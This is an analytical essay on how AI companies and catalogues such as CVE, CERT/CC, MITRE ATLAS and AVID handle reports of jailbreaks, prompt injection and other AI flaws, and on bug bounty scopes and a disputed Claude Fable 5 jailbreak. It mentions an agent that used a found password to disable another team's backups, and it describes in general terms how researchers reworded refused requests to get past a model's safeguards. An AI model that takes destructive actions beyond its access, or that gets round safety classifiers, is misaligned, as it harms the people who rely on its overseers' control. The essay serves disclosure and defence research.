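In the criteria, Google excluded jailbreaks and false statements in a user's own session. That reasoning could have extended to jailbreaks, since a chatbot's willingness to answer questions is also a useful feature that people can misuse. Google accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account, inputs that reliably fooled a security control, and theft of a confidential model's exact architecture or weights. A backdoor in one of Google's models counted only if someone used the model's output to change a victim's account or data.

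In the first year of its AI bug bounty, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to take a protective measure, a rate similar to that across Google's reward programmes. This rate is not evidence of how useful jailbreak reports would have been, because Google had already excluded them.

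Google opened a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that two of Google's security managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, admitted the scope of its AI rewards had not always been clear. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists what the new programme covers, including attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or extract a model's parameters. The highest reward in its tables is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as the Gemini app. TechRadar gives an overall maximum of $30,000.

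Google's programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. An alignment issue is a case in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developer or user intended. A prompt injection that leaks a victim's e-mail still seems to qualify as a data leak. A report about the overreaching agent that switched off the backups has a weaker case at Google than at OpenAI, because Google's list consists of attacks and nobody attacked the agent.

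SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format" for content issues, because its purpose is to bring in security and abuse reports and reward them promptly. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Google vice-presidents Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote that the feedback function in each product records the context and model version, which safety staff need to diagnose a problem. They described the remedy as "long-term, model-wide safety training". Google has also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that jailbreaks may be impossible to prevent completely.

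The point about the user's own session is convincing when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when the chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, because that endangers people outside the conversation. The point about context and versions is reasonable for a single bad answer, but a researcher who has tried one technique hundreds of times needs to submit the whole set of results, and a reporting form could include a field for the model version.

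Google's most serious argument is that the remedy is long-term, but Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, dispute the conclusion Google draws from this. They find it worrying that AI suppliers appear to be selling products they acknowledge they can never fix, or at least not directly. They accept that suppliers cannot fully prevent abuse and hallucinations with current technology, but say suppliers can still track reports, stop individual users, and shut down a chat or feature when the abuse becomes intolerable. They also want suppliers to share data with outside researchers, who could then study the harm and help decide when to intervene.

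Piao and colleagues also give an argument in Google's favour. A spell-checker will improve the grammar of an abusive letter, but nobody could report this as a bug. On this view, people now expect AI products to prevent harms they never expected older software to prevent, and a security programme need not meet the new expectation.

Google's reasons justify giving jailbreaks to a different team with a slower timetable, but not requiring researchers to report them through the same feedback function as everyone else. Anthropic faces the same technical difficulty and still pays for some jailbreaks, and under the CVE rules a flaw can be listed even if it has no fix. Google could still reasonably worry about volume, because jailbreaks are easy to produce in large numbers and most are trivial.

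### The policies of 264 suppliers

To find out how common such exclusions are, Piao and colleagues studied 264 suppliers of AI products. They took the names from product lists in nine AI categories compiled by Gartner, a market research company, to avoid a sample full of firms that merely advertised themselves as AI companies. They then searched bounty platforms, the web and each supplier's own site for disclosure policies, and found 168.

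Of these, 48 mentioned AI flaws explicitly. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages, each containing one idea, and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is a perfect score. One researcher labelled the rest.

The study found that 36% of the suppliers had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that make models, 48% mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel, while 68% of suppliers of data science and machine-learning platforms had no channel.

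Piao and colleagues sorted the suppliers into three groups by their approach to AI flaws. They called 46 suppliers "proactive" because these addressed AI flaws and offered some way to report them. Another 115 had a reporting channel but did not discuss AI. The remaining 103 were "restrictive", a misleading label because 96 of them had no channel and only seven explicitly refused AI reports. The totals are also slightly inconsistent, since the 46 proactive suppliers and the seven that refused add up to 53, more than the 48 that mentioned AI.

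The policies were much more welcoming to some kinds of flaw than to others:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small and cover only suppliers that mentioned the flaw in question, but those suppliers almost always accepted flaws described by their effect on security, such as improper access to data. They were less consistent about flaws described by an AI term or by harm to the public. Whether a finding is accepted may therefore depend on how it is described, so a researcher who can show that a jailbreak exposes another customer's data has reason to mention the exposure in the report's title.

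Piao and colleagues found that suppliers only twice, once at OpenAI, said they excluded a flaw because they could not patch it. Suppliers more often cited a lack of demonstrated impact (eight times), expected behaviour (seven), poor reproducibility (five) or low risk (four). Meta, for example, refused issues that nobody could reproduce consistently. This standard is vaguer than OpenAI's 50% threshold, so a reporter has to guess how often an attack must work.

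Piao and colleagues counted Google, Microsoft and Meta among the nine suppliers that most actively supported AI reports. Microsoft changed the AI parts of its policies more often than any other supplier, mostly to refine how it assessed and paid for findings. Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

For the 48 suppliers that mentioned AI, the researchers also compared old versions of the policies, using the Internet Archive and the change logs of bounty platforms. They found 205 changes between 2018 and August 2025, more than 57% of them to the scope or the list of eligible flaws. The travel company Tripadvisor made the first in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product. Seven companies updated their policies in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and at least twenty did in 2024. Thirteen of those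 twenty added AI flaws to their scope.

It is less certain when a company first agreed to accept reports of prompt injection. Piao and colleagues credit the software company Asana with doing so in 2020, but give both March and June as the date. People began to discuss prompt injection widely only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the entry may be an error in the archived record.

The researchers then compared the policies with about 320 reported incidents involving the suppliers that mentioned AI. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Few suppliers accepted reports about such harms. The travel site Skyscanner was an exception and provided a sample query for testing its AI for bias. The comparison is rough because the incidents came largely from news reports, which cover offensive chatbots more readily than security flaws that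 companies fix quietly.

A published policy is also an imperfect guide to what a supplier does. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI agent, patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, even though its policy did not mention AI flaws. The sample leaves out many smaller businesses that add someone else's chatbot to their websites. Piao and colleagues suspect few of these have policies on AI flaws.

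### Legal protection for the reporter

Testing someone else's computer system without permission can violate laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's policy. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. These percentages do not show whether the promises covered jailbreaks.

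The scope clause of a disclosure policy can determine whether a researcher is protected. Anthropic offers its safe harbour only for good-faith research that complies with its disclosure policy. The policy excludes red-teaming (attacking a system to test it) and adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. Someone who tests for jailbreaks therefore cannot be sure of protection, even though Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports by e-mail. A court might treat that invitation as permission, but the text is unclear on this point, and Anthropic reserves the sole right to decide who acted in good faith.

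OpenAI handled this better in its mid-2024 rules. It refused to pay for jailbreaks but expressly extended its safe harbour to research on model issues, for researchers who followed the policy. A company can therefore exclude a class of flaw from its bounty and still protect the people who study it. According to SecurityWeek, the 2026 safety bounty follows the same rules as the security bounty, with several additions.

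A safe harbour also gives the company some control over publication. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to reveal nothing about a vulnerability, not even that it exists, until they have written confirmation. It sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. A researcher who publishes without it breaks the policy and may lose the safe harbour's protection. OpenAI's 2024 rules also required confidentiality, but OpenAI aimed to authorise release within 90 days of receiving the report.

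Even a generous promise binds only the company that makes it. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may send messages through one company's mail service and open files stored with another. OpenAI tells researchers to obey the terms of the companies involved when they test its agents' connections to outside tools. Anthropic's policy does not cover systems that other companies run, even if they appear under an Anthropic web address. To test for the e-mail leak safely, a researcher would need to use only their own accounts and also check the mail provider's rules.

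Anthropic's promise also covers only legal action, so the company could still close the account of someone who repeatedly asked its model for forbidden information. Members of its paid jailbreak programme have clearer permission, because Anthropic gives them access to a version of the model for authorised testing.

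## Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

Anthropic collects universal jailbreaks from the public through a page called *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, but its security bounty excludes jailbreaks. The page's title hardly amounts to a determination by Anthropic that jailbreaks are vulnerabilities. Such a determination could matter, because when a supplier makes one about its own product, the CVE rules recommend that other CNAs agree. There are also reasonable arguments for keeping jailbreaks off the CVE List.

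### The case against

Many of a chatbot's safeguards are filters. Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic accepts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. Rule 4.1.6, which keeps most missed viruses off the CVE List, would therefore exclude most ways past these filters too.

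There is also no limit to the number of possible jailbreaks. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, explains that people can phrase the same request in infinitely many ways, which a finite set of rules cannot cover. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reaches a similar conclusion from the way models learn. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and it never generalises perfectly. If every jailbreak got a CVE ID, the list would grow as fast as people could reword their requests.

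Finally, users cannot patch a chatbot jailbreak. A hospital that read a CVE record about one would have no update to install, but the record might help people who want to misuse the chatbot.

The last two arguments would also rule out flaws that already count as vulnerabilities. Ordinary software will never be free of bugs either, which is why the CVE List exists. Anthropic makes the same comparison but adds that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. As for patches, Microsoft and Amazon have assigned CVE IDs to flaws in hosted assistants that the companies fixed themselves.

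The argument about imperfect filters is better, but it may not cover every jailbreak. Rule 4.1.6 concerns techniques for detecting attacks or limiting exploits. A model can also refuse a request without any filter, because it was trained to, and it is unclear whether a learned refusal counts as a detection technique. If it does not, the rule excludes jailbreaks that get past a classifier but does not settle whether those that get past the model itself are vulnerabilities. Most finders could not tell whether they had bypassed a classifier or the model's own training.

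### The case for

A jailbreak involves an adversary, unlike most safety flaws, and produces something the developer has forbidden. That comes close to violating a security policy, which is the second half of the CVE definition of a vulnerability. A developer can reply that its content rules are not security policy, but this is harder to argue about hacking. Anthropic has published a list of uses that its classifiers should block, including ransomware, malware and the sabotage of power and water systems, so anyone who gets the model to write ransomware has broken a written rule about computer security.

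Developers also repair particular jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They dispute Google's view that the remedy has to be long-term, and point to methods that let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

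Such a fix may not last. CNAS reports that in January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. The following month the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack, and in April the institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Safeguards that withstand 1,700 hours of testing are not "fundamentally ineffective", the phrase that rule 4.1.6 uses for one of its exceptions, but they can become much weaker in a few months without anyone changing them.

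Jailbreaks can also cause grave harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Severity strengthens the case under the CVE rules for publishing any jailbreak that counts as a vulnerability, but it does not determine whether a jailbreak counts as one.

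On balance, the CVE rules can be read to count a universal jailbreak that bypasses a written prohibition as a vulnerability, especially if the developer can block it. The case for counting a prompt that gets one rude answer out of a chatbot is much weaker.

### CERT/CC's two notes

CERT/CC has already treated some jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. In November 2024 the researcher David Kuszmar found one that could get ChatGPT to explain how to make weapons or drugs. SC Media reported that Kuszmar turned to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI had referred him to Bugcrowd, which runs its bug bounty. The bounty's rules from mid-2024 excluded most model safety issues, so the referral was unlikely to help.

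CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published its findings on 30 January 2025, after OpenAI had mitigated the problem. It classed the jailbreak as a vulnerability in the title of its report, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). When CERT/CC's staff tried the jailbreak, ChatGPT several times in a row removed their prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway. An antivirus program that misses a virus has failed to recognise it, but OpenAI's system recognised the forbidden request and still let the answer through. That looks like a specific fault in how the safeguard was built, which rule 4.1.6 allows CNAs to count as a vulnerability.

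In April 2025 CERT/CC published a second note, about two jailbreaks that needed almost no rewording to work on many companies' products. The first affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the second affected seven of the same eight. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) rates them as "of low severity on their own" but adds that the number of affected systems raises the risk. Several suppliers changed their services in response.

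The Chinese developer DeepSeek accepted the report but disputed the term "vulnerability". It replied that this was "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability", because the internal details its model appeared to reveal were made up. It also promised to keep improving the model's protection. CERT/CC then marked DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same note lists DeepSeek among the affected services.

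Neither episode required a CVE ID. CERT/CC numbered the notes VU#733789 and VU#667211, and the CVE field in its machine-readable record of the second is empty. The notes still did much of what a CVE record does by giving people a common reference for each problem. In the second case, the finders also reached seven companies through one coordinator. Five of the companies had seven weeks' notice before publication, but X, which makes the chatbot Grok, had 17 days.

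### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 the US government treated a reported jailbreak as a threat to national security. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The same day it released a version of the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with stronger safeguards against helping hackers. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing.

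Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as harmful ones. It calls this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin. A request had to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers would block some programmers' ordinary work.

Researchers at Amazon then got the model to do security work it had refused. Willison (2026) quotes an account by Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but accepted a differently worded request for routine programming help. The researchers turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. According to Anthropic, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how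 to exploit one of them.

The report reached the government, and CNAS writes that officials acted when Anthropic neither fixed the jailbreak immediately nor disabled access to the model. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, no government had used such powers to restrict an AI model before.

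The administration cited a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", but Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence.

Techzine reported that Moussouris was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report and that, in her view, no jailbreak had occurred. Kahn (2026), however, wrote in Fortune that she considered the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Moussouris and others signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. Techzine reported that more than a hundred experts objected. Senator Warner questioned whether the order had more to do with the administration's hostility to Anthropic than with national security.

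Anthropic's own tests supported the sceptics. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was minor because it unlocked only uses blocked as a safety margin, not the harmful uses the margin was meant to prevent.

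Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "bypass". It can mean getting past the safeguard, which the Amazon researchers did, because the model refused one request and granted another that led to similar results. It can also mean obtaining what the safeguard exists to prevent, which they mostly did not do. Moussouris's view is easy to understand under the second meaning, because repairing insecure code is a large part of what programmers want from such a model.

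The weak point in Anthropic's position is its description of the work in the report as routine and defensive. Its published list of uses that Fable 5 should block includes developing exploits, and in one case the model had demonstrated an exploit. Its better defence is that attackers gained nothing from the jailbreak, since they could have used any of the other models. A jailbreak can therefore violate a developer's policy without putting the public in more danger.

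Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Public access resumed on 1 July.

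The new classifier blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did, and it passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Moussouris complained in July about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while leaving the bugs in place. Most software patches don't interfere with legitimate use in this way. When the maker of a word processor fixes a buffer overflow, for example, people with ordinary documents lose nothing. A developer that has to repair a jailbreak by refusing more legitimate work has a reason to leave minor jailbreaks alone, so it needs a way to tell which ones are minor.

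### Scoring a jailbreak

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also concluded that the AI industry has no consistent way to evaluate or respond to jailbreaks. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic opened its HackerOne channel for hacking-related jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the channel unusually open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers.

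Anthropic also published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
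|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
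| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It might raise the level if the model's output is dangerous enough on its own, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another open problem, or if no fix is likely soon. A jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix can therefore become more urgent under the CJS scale, whereas OpenAI's safety bounty can reject a finding because it has no discrete fix.

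Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If the technique worked on nothing else, it would have scored zero for breadth, but Anthropic could have raised the final level because the flaw was hard to find and the software was so widely used. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it. The scoring stops there, at CJS-0, even if the prompt is public and works every time.

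A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is at the other end of the scale. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic rates this example CJS-4.

Anthropic's test results suggest that the Amazon finding would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, the same as an attack copied from a common tutorial. That rating may well be right, but it favours Anthropic, which wrote the scale after the dispute. It would be more convincing if someone else had designed the scale.

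When a jailbreak is scored against what other tools can do, its score falls as weaker and freely downloadable models improve, even though the jailbreak gives an attacker as much help as before. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because blocking one source of help achieves little if others are available. But it makes the score a poor measure of how much danger the public faces from AI-assisted hacking overall.

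Resilient Cyber objects that the four axes omit what the model can do in a given deployment. The same jailbreak matters far more in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. A rival scheme from CNAS, which uses the axes universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion, partly addresses this. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent.

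Resilient Cyber also doubts that companies should own the scale used to score their models. It would prefer the work to join an effort at an industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that OWASP project, so the recommendation is not neutral, but the concern about ownership is reasonable.

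### The private biology bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic pay much more for jailbreaks related to biological weapons and let researchers say much less about them. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for its GPT-5.5 model into a permanent private programme. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and may pay smaller sums for partial success. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

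Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for one technique that extracts detailed answers across a set of harmful biological questions. It gives accepted participants the questions and free access to a version of its model with the current safeguards. In an earlier bounty, for a safeguard it had not yet released, Anthropic offered testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in high-risk areas.

Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or any information about the models, the questions or the other participants. Anthropic may use, share and publish what they submit indefinitely, with no further obligation to the participants.

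These terms fit badly with Anthropic's policy for ordinary security flaws, in which it asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company separately. A bounty participant whose jailbreak also worked on Google's Gemini would apparently need Anthropic's permission to tell Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements do not clearly allow such reports, and the most powerful jailbreaks often work on several companies' models.

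They also object that developers grade their own failures. Anthropic decides awards at its sole discretion, using a rubric that outsiders cannot see. Developers advertise that their models have withstood expert attack, so admitting to a serious jailbreak is embarrassing, and they can easily avoid this by grading it low. Gleave's organisation works with many developers and has personal contacts at others, yet it finds that they dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for fixes. Both writers find and report jailbreaks, so they have an interest in how jailbreaks are graded. Still, the incentive they describe is real even if every grade so far has been fair.

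Outside the bounties, a report may get no substantive response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, at the address its bounty programme gives for model issues. The report's screenshots of harmful answers included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, since a written record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. This is speculation, as they partly acknowledge, and having too few staff to answer reports would produce the same result. Their claim that people outside the bounty programs have nowhere safe to send a biological jailbreak is also too strong in Anthropic's case, because its public form accepts these reports. However, Anthropic does not promise payment or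 a reply in the form's description.

There is a good case for keeping jailbreaks secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post openly, because others could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. An ordinary embargo ends when the patch arrives, but a blocked jailbreak may still work in a slightly altered form or on another company's model. Publishing Anthropic's test questions might also show an attacker what to ask. The case is stronger for biology than for hacking, because a supplier can fix a software flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen as quickly.

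That difference may explain why Anthropic has an open channel for hacking and a closed one for biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave instead attribute this to the pressure on Anthropic after the export-control order. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

The danger of publishing a prompt does not justify a permanent ban on mentioning that a jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers, either directly or through the independent clearinghouse they want. These agreements would protect nearly everything an attacker could use, and developers would mainly give up control over whether anyone hears that their safeguards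 failed.

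## What MITRE ATLAS and the AI Vulnerability Database record

MITRE ATLAS and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) are public catalogues that describe jailbreaks, but neither settles whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. ATLAS, run by the MITRE Corporation, lists jailbreaking among the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. AVID, a project of the US non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, publishes numbered reports of particular jailbreaks, as well as reports of bias, false statements and ordinary software bugs. An entry in either catalogue gives people a common reference for a problem but does not make anyone responsible for fixing it.

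### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how attackers break into conventional computer networks. The 2026.07 data release from MITRE ATLAS (2026) has 16 *tactics*, which are the goals an attacker pursues at different stages of an attack. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, such as Initial Access (getting into the system) and Exfiltration (stealing data from it). The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack on a model, for example by training a copy of it to practise on).

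A *technique* is a way of achieving a tactic, and some techniques have sub-techniques. Each technique has a maturity grade, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. The lowest grade, Feasible, means someone has made it work in a research or academic setting. The Demonstrated and Realized grades indicate stronger evidence.

ATLAS also contains case studies, which break an attack into steps and match each step to a technique. Some cover real attacks and others exercises in which researchers attacked a realistic system. Case study AML.CS0008 concerns a flaw in Proofpoint's e-mail filter that also has a CVE ID. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a page that republishes ATLAS data, the case is a five-step exercise by researchers at Silent Break Security.

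The tactics in the case study include Discovery, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Training a copy of the filter on the original's spam scores is an example of AI Attack Staging. The researchers got malicious messages past the real filter, which ATLAS calls Defense Evasion.

ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. By August 2026, according to EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, it had 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, so the comparable figure for 2025 would be 112. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) attributes more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies to a joint project with companies, much of it about language models and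 agents. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

### Why nobody has to fix an ATLAS technique

A CVE record names a product, so the supplier can usually tell that it has something to fix. An ATLAS technique describes what an attacker does, which may not depend on anyone's mistake. For example, the first technique in the catalogue is to search published research and technical documents for clues about how a company uses AI. No patch can prevent this, and a company that stopped its researchers from publishing would give up a lot for a small gain in security.

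Pispa and Halunen review several frameworks in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* and similarly describe ATLAS as a framework of attack vectors, not vulnerabilities. They note that one vulnerability can enable several kinds of attack. A technique therefore cannot uniquely identify a flaw. They add that some techniques rely on a product or public interface working as intended.

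ATLAS lists mitigations, but *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes them as security concepts and classes of technology. Those added in 2024 include training a generative model to follow safety policies, which only someone able to train the model can do, and logging access to models, which is usually up to whoever runs the system. Readers have to work out for themselves which mitigations they can apply.

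This suits the organisations that support ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 of them, including banks, security companies, a hospital operator and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most of the 16 are more likely to defend AI systems than to train leading models. A bank can use ATLAS to plan a test attack on its own chatbot, whether or not the model's developer accepts that anything is wrong.

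Describing attacks also avoids some disputes about what counts as a vulnerability. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI workloads across many computers. One of its interfaces let people start jobs without checking that they had permission, but security scans did not report this because people disagreed about whether it was a feature or a vulnerability. Colter and colleagues report that unknown attackers used the interface for seven months to steal information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion. ATLAS published the attack as a case study called ShadowRay without having to settle the disagreement. But the case study appeared after the damage, so it could not replace the warning a scan could have given.

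### Failures without an attacker

Every ATLAS tactic description begins with something "the adversary" is doing, so a model's mistakes belong in ATLAS only if an attacker can exploit them. In 2024 MITRE added techniques for discovering a model's hallucinations and for publishing things the model has invented. For example, a coding assistant might recommend a software package that does not exist, and an attacker can then publish malicious code under that name. ATLAS does not cover a chatbot inventing a drug dose if nobody exploits the error, because no attack has taken place.

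The agent that found a password and switched off another team's backups fits the ATLAS tactics only if one treats the agent itself as the adversary. Its use of the password would then resemble Credential Access, and the loss of the backups would count as Impact, the tactic that includes disrupting availability. This classification might help a security team detect such behaviour, since the agent's traces in the logs could look much like those of a human intruder. But it is misleading as an explanation of the behaviour, because the agent was trying to speed up a database. The model that ranks job applicants unfairly fits none of the 16 tactics.

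MITRE accepts reports of accidents through a related scheme, the AI Incident Sharing initiative, although the public ATLAS catalogue has no obvious place for them. MITRE (2024) announced the initiative on 2 October 2024 for "attacks or accidents" involving AI systems in operation.

### Who may see the incident data

Anyone can submit an incident through the scheme's public website. MITRE anonymises the data and shares it only with a community of trusted contributors. It considers each submitter's organisation for membership of this community, but the announcement does not explain how this applies to researchers without an organisation.

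Longpre and colleagues counted 53 fields on the form, more than on any of the other eleven they surveyed, although only 15 are compulsory. Reporters cannot remain anonymous to MITRE. The scheme records the affected AI components and users, how the incident was detected, and details of the attacker, which the OECD's incident format omits. It stores reports in STIX, a standard format for threat information, so that members can load them into their existing security tools.

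MITRE compares the scheme to one it runs for aviation, which collects safety data to find hazards. The case for confidentiality is that a bank may describe an embarrassing failure to a closed group but not to the public. However, outsiders cannot check how many incidents MITRE has received or how serious they were. The developer of a model involved in an incident may also hear nothing about it unless the developer belongs to the community or the affected organisation tells it.

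### AVID's two views of a failure

AVID covers failures whether or not anyone caused them deliberately. Its *Introduction* describes the database as a bridge between the conventional bugs in the National Vulnerability Database, the attacks in ATLAS and the harmful events in the AI Incident Database. AVID was also meant to add the unintentional failures that the security catalogues miss.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) classifies failures in two ways, which its *Taxonomy Library* calls views. The *effect* view is for auditors, who need to know what kind of harm a system might do. It has three domains, Security, Ethics and Performance, each divided into categories and subcategories. The *lifecycle* view is for developers, who need to know when in their work a problem arises. Its six stages come from a standard process for data-mining projects: business understanding, data understanding,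 data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment.

The effect view classifies a failure by its result, and the lifecycle view by the stage where it arose. The unfair ranking of job applicants would belong under Ethics in the effect view. Its lifecycle stage might be data preparation if the cause was past hiring decisions that favoured one group, so the developer would know where to look. If an employer caused the failure by using the model for a job it was never tested on, the stage would be deployment, and the developer might have little to change.

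Pispa and Halunen criticise this scheme for leaving out vulnerabilities that arise after deployment, such as those caused by a slowly degrading sensor. This is partly fair, because AVID has a deployment stage, where it files the Proofpoint flaw, but no separate stage for maintaining a system or retraining its model. They also find the category "environmental safety" too broad and "excessive queries" too narrow. Finally, they ask what the actual vulnerability is when a developer cannot explain how a model works, which AVID treats as its own category. They assume here that a vulnerability must let someone do something, as the CVE Program's narrower definition requires, but AVID's designers evidently did not.

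### Reports and vulnerabilities in AVID

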